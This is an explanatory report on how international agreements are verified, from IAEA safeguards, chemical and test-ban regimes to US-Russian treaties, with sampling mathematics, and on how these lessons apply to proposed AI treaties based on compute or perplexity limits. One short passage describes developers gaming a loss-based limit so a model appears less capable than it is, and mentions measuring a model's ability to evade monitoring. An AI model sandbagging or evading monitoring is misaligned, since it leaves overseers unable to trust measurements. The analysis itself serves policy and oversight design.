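# Verifying international agreements on dangerous technologies: what monitoring can detect, and how to check the monitors

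## What verification is and who carries it out

In arms control, verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. When a government signs a treaty limiting its missiles, its nerve gas or, in proposals now under discussion, the computing power it devotes to artificial intelligence, the other signatories want to know whether they would find out if it cheated. Since the 1960s states have built several systems to detect cheating. International agencies run some and rival governments run others, and people who hope for agreements on AI have begun to study both.

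One such system kept American inspectors outside a Russian missile factory for two decades. *If you can't trust then verify*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, recounts that they X-rayed any container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors likewise monitored American output in Utah. Neither side had to trust the other, because any missile leaving the factory had to pass the other country's inspectors.

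### Declarations, detection and deterrence

*Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) and the London research centre VERTIC, treats monitoring as one part of verification. Monitoring is collecting information, through seismometers, cameras, satellites or people on site. Verification also includes judging what that information means. The monitoring body is the organisation or group of states that collects the information, and a different body may judge what it means.

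Most verification systems start from a declaration, in which a party states what it has, where it is and what it is for. A declaration is correct if what it states is true, and complete if it omits nothing relevant. If a state accurately reports the fuel in three reactors but doesn't report a fourth reactor, its declaration is correct but incomplete. Inspectors can test correctness by going to the reported places and measuring. To test completeness, they have to look for something without knowing where it is or whether it exists.

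The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body in Vienna, checks civilian nuclear programmes through what it calls safeguards. In 2024 it applied safeguards for 190 states, with more than 3,000 field activities at over 1,300 sites. It confirmed that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use in 75 of those states, according to DevelopmentAid's *IAEA confirms safeguards in place for 190 States in 2024*. It drew no conclusion for another 15 because they still had an old form of agreement for states with little or no nuclear material. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* describes the limits of that agreement. In India, Israel and Pakistan the agency checks only specified items, and the five recognised nuclear-weapon states accept inspection voluntarily. For the remaining 92 states, the agency could confirm that declared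 material had stayed in peaceful use but could not yet rule out undeclared material.

Detection means noticing a violation, preferably early enough for the other parties to respond. Deterrence means that the risk of detection discourages a government that is still deciding whether to violate the agreement. In its glossary of safeguards terms, the IAEA (2022) calls deterrence essentially impossible to quantify but expects it to grow with the agency's ability to detect violations. It promises "credible" rather than absolute assurance. UNIDIR and VERTIC also consider complete verifiability unattainable, and they think it unnecessary because a government that cheats can never be sure of going unnoticed. Designers must therefore decide how large a violation the system must catch, how soon, and with what certainty. Deterrence does not work on a government that does not mind being caught, and a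 government that cheats successfully may even benefit from the system by pointing to its clean inspections.

A treaty's wording affects how easy it is to verify. UNIDIR and VERTIC point out that a total ban is almost always easier to verify than a ceiling, because under a ban a single missile is a violation and nobody has to count. This encouraged the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate all their intermediate-range nuclear missiles in the INF Treaty of 1987 rather than keep a few.

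### Checking civilian industry and checking a rival's weapons

Nuclear verification has two main forms, and Panda and McKeon (2026) complain in *Trust, but P(verify)* that writers on AI switch between them too freely. IAEA safeguards apply within a state that has promised to have no nuclear weapons but runs a civilian nuclear industry. Inspectors check whether the state has diverted material from that industry to make a bomb. Arms-control verification takes place between states that have agreed to limit or stop some military activity, often while keeping large arsenals, and each judges whether the other is complying. Its methods are not standardised. Verification under the INF Treaty was extremely intrusive, while the test-ban network works entirely from a distance.

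The two also differ in who has to accept inspection. Arms control between rivals is usually reciprocal, so a government that wants to inspect the other side's bases has to open its own. Safeguards apply unevenly, because the nuclear-weapon states have no treaty obligation to accept them. These states voluntarily let the IAEA into some civilian plants, partly to calm other countries' fears that being inspected would put their own nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage.

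An AI agreement between great powers would not fit either form well. Most of the equipment would be in civilian hands, as under safeguards, but the parties would be rivals with a strong interest in each other's secrets. Panda and McKeon expect the main obstacles to be political, as they have been for nuclear agreements, no matter how good the technical proposals become.

### The main regimes

Most practical experience with verification comes from five arrangements. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares the powers and governance of four of them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) covers the nuclear ones, including the test ban.

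| Regime | What it limits | Who inspects | With what rights | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty | No nuclear weapons for states outside the recognised five; nuclear material must stay in peaceful use | IAEA | Measurement and surveillance at declared sites; wider access where a state has accepted an Additional Protocol | IAEA Board of Governors (35 states), which can refer a case to the UN Security Council |
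| Chemical Weapons Convention | Total ban; destruction of existing stocks | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | Routine inspections; challenge inspections, at another member's request, which the suspect cannot refuse | OPCW Executive Council (41 states) and the conference of members |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (not in force) | All nuclear explosions | Test-ban organisation (CTBTO), through about 300 sensor stations | Remote sensing now; on-site inspection only after entry into force | Governments now; the treaty's executive body and conference after entry into force |
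| Biological Weapons Convention | Total ban | Nobody | Voluntary exchange of information | Member states, by consultation |
| US-Russian arms treaties, ending with New START (2011–2026) | Under New START, 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 800 launchers in all | Each side inspects the other | Under New START, 18 inspections and two data exchanges a year; no interference with the other's satellites | Each government; a joint commission handles disputes by consensus |

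These rights vary greatly in strength. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about arms control in general. Even the stronger bodies do not enforce agreements. The IAEA can report a violation, but the Security Council decides on sanctions or military action. The test-ban organisation cannot send inspectors to a suspected test site until 44 named states have ratified the treaty, and several have not.

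Treaty organisations also depend on evidence from outside sources. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) sorts the evidence the IAEA uses into three streams: what the state reports about itself, what inspectors collect, and everything else, including satellite photographs, trade journals and information that one state volunteers about another. Analysts compare the streams, so to escape notice a false declaration has to match sources that the state does not control. Governments that have their own satellites and other remote sensors, which treaties call "national technical means", usually keep doing their own checks, regardless of what an agency concludes. The US-Soviet treaties of the 1970s relied on such means alone, and the INF Treaty was the first to add inspectors. Private groups can also contribute. A consortium called Landmine Monitor, for example,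 collects and publishes information every year on each country's conduct under the landmine ban.

New START shows how much harder it is to verify a limit without inspections. The two sides suspended inspections during the pandemic, Russia then refused to resume them, and in February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation while promising to respect the numerical limits. *The End of New START*, a fact sheet from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports that American officials detected no breakout, but in three consecutive annual reports they could not confirm that Russia was within the warhead limit. Satellites can count silos but not the warheads on each missile. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, quotes the Russian foreign minister telling parliament six days later that Russia would keep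 to the old limits as long as the United States did. Neither government now has a right to inspect the other's forces to check this.

### What makes a technology easy or hard to check

Inspectors can also achieve more when the forbidden product needs scarce inputs, when making it takes facilities that outsiders can see, and when peaceful use looks different from forbidden use.

Plutonium is easier to track than nerve agents, pathogens or AI chips, partly because it is scarce. Baker explains that getting weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a nuclear weapon, harder than designing or assembling it, and that uranium and plutonium are relatively rare and emit radiation. An agency that tracks the material has therefore dealt with most of the problem. Nerve agents are harder to track because their ingredients are also used in ordinary industry. The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons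 Convention could not follow every relevant chemical, so they sorted the worrying ones into three lists, each with a different level of checking. An inventory of pathogens is of little use, since a small sample can grow into a large one. AI chips fall between plutonium and nerve agents. They are specialised manufactured goods that inspectors can count, and large training runs need thousands of them, but a chip in storage emits nothing that would reveal its location.

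Reactors and the plants that extract plutonium from spent fuel are big industrial sites, and nearly all states have agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are. Chemical factories are visible too, but there are so many that monitoring each one continuously would be very expensive, so verification relies on declarations, data analysis and random visits instead. A laboratory that grows dangerous microbes can fit inside an ordinary building. The largest AI data centres are conspicuous because of their size and electricity use. Smaller groups of chips are easier to overlook, and Baker's case for verifying AI rules covers only industrial-scale development.

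The history of rockets shows how much can depend on telling peaceful from forbidden use. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the military, so the Americans wanted inspections of both, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s the military missiles stood in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres. The United States dropped its demand for inspections, and the two governments agreed on limits. Vaynman and Volpe draw this history from declassified intelligence estimates in *Dual Use Deception*, and argue that the change in the rockets mattered independently of any improvement in satellites.

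The permitted and prohibited uses of plutonium, nerve agents, pathogens and AI chips have never been easy to separate. The operator of a civilian reactor can use it to irradiate undeclared uranium and produce plutonium. Peaceful and military work in chemistry and biology can use the same equipment, and some lethal microbes have legitimate uses in research. A data centre looks the same from the outside whether its chips are training a permitted model or a prohibited one, so an inspector has to learn something about the computation itself.

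Closer inspection can also reveal unrelated information, and how much it reveals depends on how widely a society uses the technology. Nuclear plants are separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so foreign inspectors learn little there about anything else, but they might learn a great deal in a drone factory. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of hard-to-distinguish and widely used technology a "dead zone" for arms control, and place drones and cyber weapons in it. Their scheme doesn't explain why the chemical treaty has intrusive inspections and the biological treaty has none, because it gives chemical weapons and, from 1953, biological weapons identical scores: hard to distinguish from civilian work, narrow in military use, and wide in civilian use. Scarcity and visibility probably account for part of the difference, since a military stock of nerve agent takes bulk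 ingredients and a plant to process them. Politics accounts for some of the rest. As Wasil and colleagues note, the United States rejected a verification proposal for the biological treaty over concerns about proprietary information. The chemical industry had similar fears about the chemical treaty, but by 2003 UNIDIR and VERTIC had reported that those fears had not come true.

AI chips have no score in this data set, which excludes components such as microprocessors. But Vaynman and Volpe say that most of the excluded technologies would count as both hard to distinguish and highly integrated, which would put AI chips in the dead zone. Baker is more hopeful. He argues that if engineers can build secure and affordable ways to check a chip's work without exposing the user's data or software, the foreseeable difficulties will be no greater than those already managed in nuclear treaties. The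 disagreement is largely about whether engineers can build such checks.

### Who checks the monitoring body

A monitoring body with enough access to detect cheating can also do harm. UNIDIR and VERTIC accept that inspectors will inevitably pick up information unrelated to the treaty. Someone who visits a base to examine one weapon, for example, sees others. A government that backs the inspectors can exploit this deliberately, as the United States did when it spied through UN inspectors in Iraq in the 1990s, and what it learns may help it choose targets in a war. The body can also treat countries unequally. The IAEA relies partly on tips from national intelligence agencies to find suspect sites, so the countries with the best satellites and spies can steer its attention towards their enemies and away from their friends. A few powerful members might even take control of the body through its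 budget or the seats on its board. The monitoring body therefore needs checking too, but the obvious protections, such as letting states veto particular inspectors or cover secret equipment, can also help a state hide violations.

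## Deciding what must be detected, how soon and how surely

No verification system can prove compliance, so designers instead choose a violation size, a deadline, and a detection probability, which is the chance of detecting a violation of that size before the deadline. This probability depends on the deadline. If inspectors have a 50 per cent chance each year of noticing a continuing violation, independent of earlier years, they have a 75 per cent chance of noticing it within two years and about 94 per cent within four. Designers also have to limit false alarms, which are signals of a violation where there is none, because governments will stop listening to a body that reports every oddity as cheating.

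### The IAEA's numbers

The IAEA measures violations in units called significant quantities. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a bomb "cannot be excluded". For plutonium it is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235, it is the amount that contains 25 kg of that isotope. Both figures allow for losses during manufacture.

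The agency's planners set deadlines by starting from the conversion time, the time a state would need to turn diverted material into finished metal parts for a bomb. They assume the state already has the secret workshops it needs and has tested everything except the nuclear parts. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) compares these estimates with the agency's timeliness goals, its target times for detecting a sudden diversion.

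| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg plutonium; 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in fresh compounds such as oxides | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, inside used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

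The model safeguards agreement promised "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" but defined neither term, so in 1977 an advisory group of technical experts proposed figures, including some for detection probability and false alarms. The group offered them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, and the agency accepted them as such. Planners now tailor their targets to each state. They may allow longer deadlines where the agency has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear activities, since such a state probably has no secret workshops either. Detection probabilities also vary with the task. For example, the agency's glossary describes a fresh-fuel inspection with a 50 per cent chance of finding gross defects, which inspectors can achieve by measuring only a sample of the items.

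Cochran thinks the quantities are far too large. He and colleagues at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed cutting those for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about an eighth. They estimate that a skilled designer could get a 20-kiloton explosion, roughly the size of the Nagasaki bomb, from 3 kg of plutonium, and an unskilled one from 6 kg. The figure for low-enriched uranium also looks too large. One significant quantity of uranium enriched to just under 20 per cent weighs about 375 kg, and a state that enriched it further would have three significant quantities of weapon-grade uranium.

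The US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kg for plutonium, while the IAEA uses 8 kg. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) estimates that if the IAEA adopted 4 kg, its inspectors would have to visit about twice as often. The agency is chronically short of money, so member states treat any change to the figure as a political matter, and 8 kg has lasted partly because a smaller figure would cost more.

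Cochran's criticism of the deadlines is harder to answer. He accepts that a prepared state could turn metal into bomb parts in seven to ten days, and estimates that Los Alamos finished the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. Yet the agency gives itself a month to detect a diversion, so it could meet its goal and still detect the diversion some three weeks after the parts were ready. Shortening the goal to ten days would not help much, because agency staff would still have to report to their board, and the board to the Security Council, before diplomats could begin to apply pressure. In practice, inspectors also visit less often than the goals imply. If Cochran is right, inspection alone cannot give useful warning about separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so an agreement also has to limit how much of them a state may hold.

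### How much detection deters cheating

Governments also want inspections to discourage cheating, and a simple model shows how high the detection probability has to be for that. Suppose a government gains G if it cheats unnoticed. If the others catch it, it loses the gain and suffers a penalty P. If it complies, it gains and loses nothing. With a probability p of being caught, its expected return from cheating is

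(1 − p) × G − p × P.

A government that cares only about expected return will cheat when this is above zero, which means when

p < G / (G + P).

If a government's gain from undetected cheating equals the penalty for being caught, it cheats only when its chance of being caught is below 50 per cent. If the gain is nine times the penalty, it cheats whenever that chance is below 90 per cent. A system that catches 70 per cent of violations would therefore deter the first government but not the second. To deter the second, the other parties could raise the detection rate above 90 per cent or increase the penalty ninefold, which would lower the threshold to 50 per cent.

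The model assumes that a government loses everything it gained when it is caught. This is often false, because a state that has already built a bomb or trained a powerful AI model may keep it. If the gain is nine times the penalty and the state keeps more than a ninth of that gain after discovery, it is better off cheating even when detection is certain. Late detection can therefore fail to deter cheating.

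False alarms also weaken deterrence, because they make compliance less safe. If other governments would wrongly punish a complying government one time in ten, the threshold in the equal-stakes case rises from 50 to 55 per cent. The model also leaves out much about how governments behave. Leaders act on the probability they believe in, which may differ from the true one, and some enjoy risk. The penalty depends on whether other governments will impose it. Nobody can measure G or P for a real government, but the inequality is still useful for comparing designs, because it shows that the required detection probability depends on the stakes and the likely punishment as well as on the technology.

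### Three inspections or seven

In the early 1960s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to ban all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Western governments wanted the right to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors each year. Moscow offered three visits a year. Washington first asked for about twenty, then came down to seven. In a joint letter sent to Nikita Khrushchev in April 1963, President Kennedy and Prime Minister Macmillan attributed the gap to "two different lines of reasoning" and thought it could be closed (Department of State, 1963).

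Khrushchev maintained that more than three inspections would amount to spying. American officials argued that the Soviets could conceal underground tests smaller than five kilotons, though The Harvard Crimson reported in March 1963 that advances in seismology had made the demand for inspections look unwarranted. The administration was divided over how many inspections it needed, according to the Department of State's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, thought some were necessary because so little was known about Soviet earthquakes.

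An invented example shows why science could not settle the number of inspections. Suppose seismometers recorded 50 unexplained tremors a year, inspectors chose among them at random, and a visit to the right place always revealed a test. If one of the tremors were a secret test, seven visits would have a 14 per cent chance of finding it, and three visits 6 per cent. If five were tests, the chances of finding at least one would be about 55 and 28 per cent. Whether seven visits are enough depends on whether a single test matters or only a series, and on how much doubt a government will accept. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that the same was true of the real dispute, where neither number came from a technical expert and both were political judgements about how much uncertainty to tolerate.

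The two sides looked for a compromise. A newspaper report from that April, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, cited unnamed sources for a Western offer of about 30 visits over seven years, or slightly more than four a year. Confusion about an earlier offer made bargaining harder. Soviet officials believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had already offered two to four visits in informal talks without an interpreter, while Dean insisted he had said eight to ten.

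Another obstacle was that the governments had not settled how inspectors would work. Moscow wanted to fix the quota before the procedures, and the West wanted the reverse. On 15 July Khrushchev withdrew the offer of inspections entirely, as the American envoy Averell Harriman reported in a telegram quoted in the Department of State's *Editorial Note*. Unable to agree on how to check a full ban, the three governments signed a treaty in August that banned tests only in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where they could check compliance without inspectors. Underground testing remained legal.

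### Violations that matter militarily

In the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, the agency's deputy director explained what President Reagan meant by "effective verification" of the INF Treaty. The United States wanted to know if the other side had exceeded the limits in any militarily significant way, and to know in time to respond. This standard defines how large a violation must be detected and how soon, but not with what probability. William Colby, a former head of the CIA, applied the same reasoning when he urged senators to approve the treaty. The Los Angeles Times (1988) quotes him conceding that the Soviets could hide "a single weapon, or several weapons", but not "an effective military force".

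The standard lets a government accept a treaty that it cannot check perfectly. Panda and McKeon likewise advise AI researchers against designing verification around the worst case. But people disagree about what is significant. The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk clearly broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, yet Hafemeister, a former Senate arms-control staff member, records it as not militarily significant. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, by contrast, complained more generally that Soviet violations had not been deterred and had often mattered militarily, as with the development of the SS-25 missile.

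The deterrence model gives the critics some support. If governments overlook every violation they consider insignificant, there is no penalty for a small violation, and a party will commit one whenever it has any chance of escaping notice. Small violations may then add up to a large one. Parties that adopt the standard therefore need some response to small violations, even if they would not abandon the treaty over them.

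### Compute thresholds for AI

Most detailed proposals for an AI treaty define a violation by compute, the processing power used to train or run a model. They measure it as a total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which name thresholds. Those four, all from 2025, are an agreement drafted by Aaron Scher and colleagues for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety organisation; a "pause button" designed by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues; *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues; and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre.

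| Proposal | Training banned above | Training monitored or licensed above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for further training of an existing model) | 10^22 FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |

The highest ban is a thousand times the lowest. According to *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026), a developer would need about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to reach 10^27 FLOP within two years. At the same rate, 1,000 H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP in about five months. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can still find most data centres ten times that size. The MIRI draft would also require registration of any cluster of chips above the equivalent of 16 H100s with a certain amount of memory. Sixteen H100s would pass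 the draft's monitoring threshold in about nine days but would take two and a half years to reach its ban.

Any such threshold becomes less useful over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Parshall puts the current improvement at about threefold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take 10^26 in about two years and 10^25 in about four, so a developer could reach it without breaking a ban set at 10^27. A treaty that also restrained research might slow the improvement to 50 per cent a year, the rate Parshall assumes under a MIRI-style regime, and each tenfold fall would then take nearly six years. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the threshold must come down to keep covering the same dangers. But a lower threshold applies to more companies and smaller sites, which makes it more expensive to enforce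 and violations easier to hide. Better chips add to the difficulty because they fit the same compute into a smaller building.

Parshall also proposes a deadline for detection, based on how quickly a secret training run becomes obsolete. Chips and algorithms improve and budgets grow, so a developer who starts a very long run will be overtaken by one who starts later with better tools. The longest run worth starting lasts 1 / (h + s + i) years, where h, s and i are the yearly growth rates of hardware value for money, algorithmic efficiency and spending. With growth of 6, 50 and 3 per cent, converted to continuous rates, the sum is 0.49, which gives a limit of about two years. Parshall therefore aims for discovery within two years, and estimates how many inspections would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one site in a hidden network.

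A two-year detection deadline suits a ban set at 10^27 FLOP better than one set at 10^25, which a modest hidden site could violate and benefit from within months. The IAEA's conversion times are the better precedent here because they are based on how soon a violator could have a finished weapon. The right deadline also depends on what the parties would do with a warning. Daley considers a US-Chinese agreement that would let both sides keep developing AI but require them to declare large training runs in advance. Each side would then have to detect a violation early enough to mobilise a response. A government that believed a short lead would bring lasting dominance would have little reason to give its rival advance warning.

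### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity instead of the compute behind them, and base shared safety standards on that measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. At each step, the model assigns a probability to the word fragment that actually comes next. The loss is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments.

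OpenAI measures loss on its private code, which it keeps out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the results: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Assuming natural logarithms, these are perplexities of about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and to cross each one only when they are good enough at understanding and monitoring AI. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, then called on 30 November for agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards in place before each step up.

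Unlike a compute threshold, a limit on loss does not weaken as algorithms improve. A loss of 0.76 counts the same even if a developer reaches it with a tenth of the usual compute. An employee of the AI evaluation group METR, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), preferred perplexity to compute for this reason but doubted that it was exactly the right measure.

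Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that loss describes a model after its first stage of training, on large amounts of text, and does not reflect what the model gains in reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards successful answers. According to the figures reproduced in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876 and scored 137 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, while OpenAI's o3 had a loss of about 0.902 and scored 149. A limit barring losses below 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

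Kaplan also objects that the measure is easy to game, because a developer can shift the number by changing the mix of training data or the format of the test. A company under a limit would want its model to look worse than it is. It might train on less code or present the test code in an unfamiliar layout, then make up any lost ability in reinforcement learning.

Nobody outside the company could currently catch this. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) points out that each company tests on its own code, so their scores are not comparable, and that Altman and Brockman named no outside verifier. A reported loss is therefore only a declaration. Outsiders would have to run a common secret test on the actual model to check that the declaration is correct, and establish that the company had no better model elsewhere to check that it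 is complete. Kaplan suggests placing outside evaluators inside the companies and tracking several measures together, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A common test would make gaming harder, but loss would still not reflect reinforcement learning, so at least one other measure is necessary.

### Whether the rule reduces the danger

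Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on loss would push developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he warns "may be a more dangerous path". Even if inspectors could measure loss perfectly and confirmed that every company was complying, the danger could still grow.

Compute thresholds have a similar weakness. Suppose that half of the training runs capable of producing a dangerous model fall below the threshold and so are not monitored. Monitoring that catches 95 per cent of runs above the threshold would then catch 47.5 per cent of all the dangerous runs, and perfect monitoring would catch only 50 per cent. The parties would gain more by lowering the threshold than by improving the monitoring.

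Nuclear negotiators have a firmer basis for setting limits, because nobody can build a nuclear weapon without plutonium or enriched uranium, even if experts disagree about how many kilograms it takes. The link between the compute used to train a model and the model's dangerous abilities is looser and changes every year. Inspectors cannot establish this link by counting chips. They need separate tests of what models trained with a given amount of compute can do, and a treaty that sets a compute threshold needs a procedure for changing it when the test results change.

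## Checking declared materials and sites

Before an IAEA inspection, the operator of a nuclear facility counts and measures all the material there, and the government sends the agency an itemised inventory. According to Krawec, each entry gives the kind of material, its quantity, location and form (pellets, powder, gas or solution), and any change since the last report. Inspectors then visit the site to check the entries. Their methods work well for items they can count, but less well for liquids and powders flowing through a large plant. All of these methods require the state to keep letting inspectors in.

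### Plans, books and counts

Some checking can happen before any material arrives. The state sends the IAEA the plans of a new plant, and inspectors compare them with the building. They look for pipes or hatches that the plans omit and decide where cameras should go. They repeat the check over the plant's life because an operator could add a pipe later. Under the original rule, a state normally had to send the plans at least 180 days before the plant received nuclear material. A later version, modified Code 3.1, requires the first details as soon as the government decides to build. Iran stopped applying modified Code 3.1 in February 2021. As a result, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the agency has had no early design information for any of the new reactors Iran has announced.

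Once a plant is running, inspectors audit its books by comparing the operator's ledgers with the government's reports, and shipping records with the recipient's. If one country's records show 40 fuel assemblies leaving and another's show 39 arriving, at least one of them is wrong. A state that wants to falsify its record of a shipment abroad therefore needs a foreign partner to falsify the receipt.

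Inspectors then count the items. At an ordinary power reactor, much of the check consists of counting, because the fuel comes in large numbered assemblies that nobody routinely needs to open. But a count cannot show what is inside a container, and an operator could have replaced the contents with something of the same weight. Inspectors therefore also measure the radiation from some items or take small samples for laboratory analysis.

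### How many items to measure

Measuring everything would take too long, so inspectors choose items at random. Suppose a store holds N containers, the operator has falsified d of them, and the inspectors will accept a chance b of missing every falsified one. They need to measure about

n = N × (1 − b^(1/d))

containers. The rule follows from the chance of overlooking a single container. A random sample of n leaves out any particular container with probability 1 − n/N, so it leaves out all d falsified ones with a probability of roughly (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to b and solving for n gives the rule.

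With 1,000 containers, 10 of them falsified, and a 90 per cent detection probability, b is 0.1 and its tenth root is about 0.794. The inspectors must measure about 206 containers. (The exact calculation gives 205.) The number changes steeply with d:

| Falsified containers, out of 1,000 | Sample for 50% detection | Sample for 90% detection | Sample for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 900 | 950 |
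| 2 | 293 | 684 | 776 |
| 5 | 129 | 369 | 451 |
| 10 | 67 | 206 | 259 |
| 20 | 34 | 109 | 139 |
| 100 | 7 | 23 | 30 |

Inspectors do not know d, so planners calculate it from the amount of material they want to be able to detect. If each container holds 0.8 kg of plutonium, a state has to empty ten to get 8 kg, which is one significant quantity. If each holds 4 kg, it has to empty only two, and the sample needed for a 90 per cent chance of detection rises from 206 containers to 684. Storing dangerous material in small containers therefore makes it easier to check.

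For a given share of falsified items, the size of the store hardly affects how many an inspector needs to check. Krawec suggests that AI developers could file a similar inventory of the hardware in each data centre, down to the individual chips. If such a list named 100,000 chips and 1,000 of them were missing or fake, an inspector who checked 230 at random would have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of those. Krawec rates the idea's feasibility as low for now, because no international body has the power to demand such a list.

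The rule also assumes that measuring a falsified container always exposes it. An operator could empty 10 containers, leaving 10 crude fakes, or get the same amount of plutonium by taking a tenth of the contents from each of 100 containers, which would then look almost normal. In the second case, the required sample falls from 206 to 23, but the inspectors need an instrument accurate enough to detect that a tenth is missing. In practice they use a quick instrument on many items and a slower, more precise one on a few. *An innovative training course on sampling plans using virtual reality* (2022) describes exercises that show inspectors how a sampling plan depends on both the chance of selecting a falsified item and the chance of identifying it.

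If a measurement exposes a falsified container with probability q, inspectors have to measure n/q containers instead of n. At q = 0.5, they need about 411 containers instead of 206. At q = 0.2, n/q is more than the 1,000 containers in the store, and measuring all of them would give only an 89 per cent chance of finding a fake. Measuring them all again would help only if the second measurement's errors were independent of the first's, but a well-made dummy that passes a measurement once will probably pass again with the same instrument.

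### Seals, cameras and continuity of knowledge

A measurement shows what a container holds only on the day it is taken. An operator could empty the container the next morning, or bring in containers from another site to fill a gap during an inspection count. Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor containers between visits.

A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, though it cannot prevent them from doing so. The agency's traditional metal seal closes over the ends of a wire. Its inner surface has a unique pattern of scratches, which staff photograph beforehand and check against the photographs when an inspector brings the seal back. Some newer seals use a loop of optical fibre and record the time of any break. Cameras in tamper-evident housings take pictures at intervals shorter than the time needed to move a container. The unbroken record from seals, cameras and visits is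 called continuity of knowledge, and it lets inspectors rely on old measurements. If a camera fails or a seal breaks, they have to remeasure anything that someone could have touched in the meantime.

Inspectors who lose track of a stock can measure it again if it is still there, but a gap in the record of production is harder to repair because the goods may have gone elsewhere. In November 2021, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026), the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, complained that inspectors could not restore surveillance at a workshop in Karaj because Iran refused them access. The workshop made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The IAEA has had no access to Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021 and no longer knows how many centrifuges the country has. Even if inspectors visited the workshops now, they could not determine how many machines had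 left since then.

### Material unaccounted for

At plants that process nuclear material as liquid or powder, inspectors also have to close a material balance. For a given area and period, they calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg, it should have 550 kg left. If it measures only 548.5 kg, then 1.5 kg is unaccounted for. Someone may have taken it, but it may also have stuck to the inside of the pipes or gone out with the waste, or the difference may be measurement error. Even if the two figures matched, some plutonium could still be missing, because a measurement error can cancel out a real loss.

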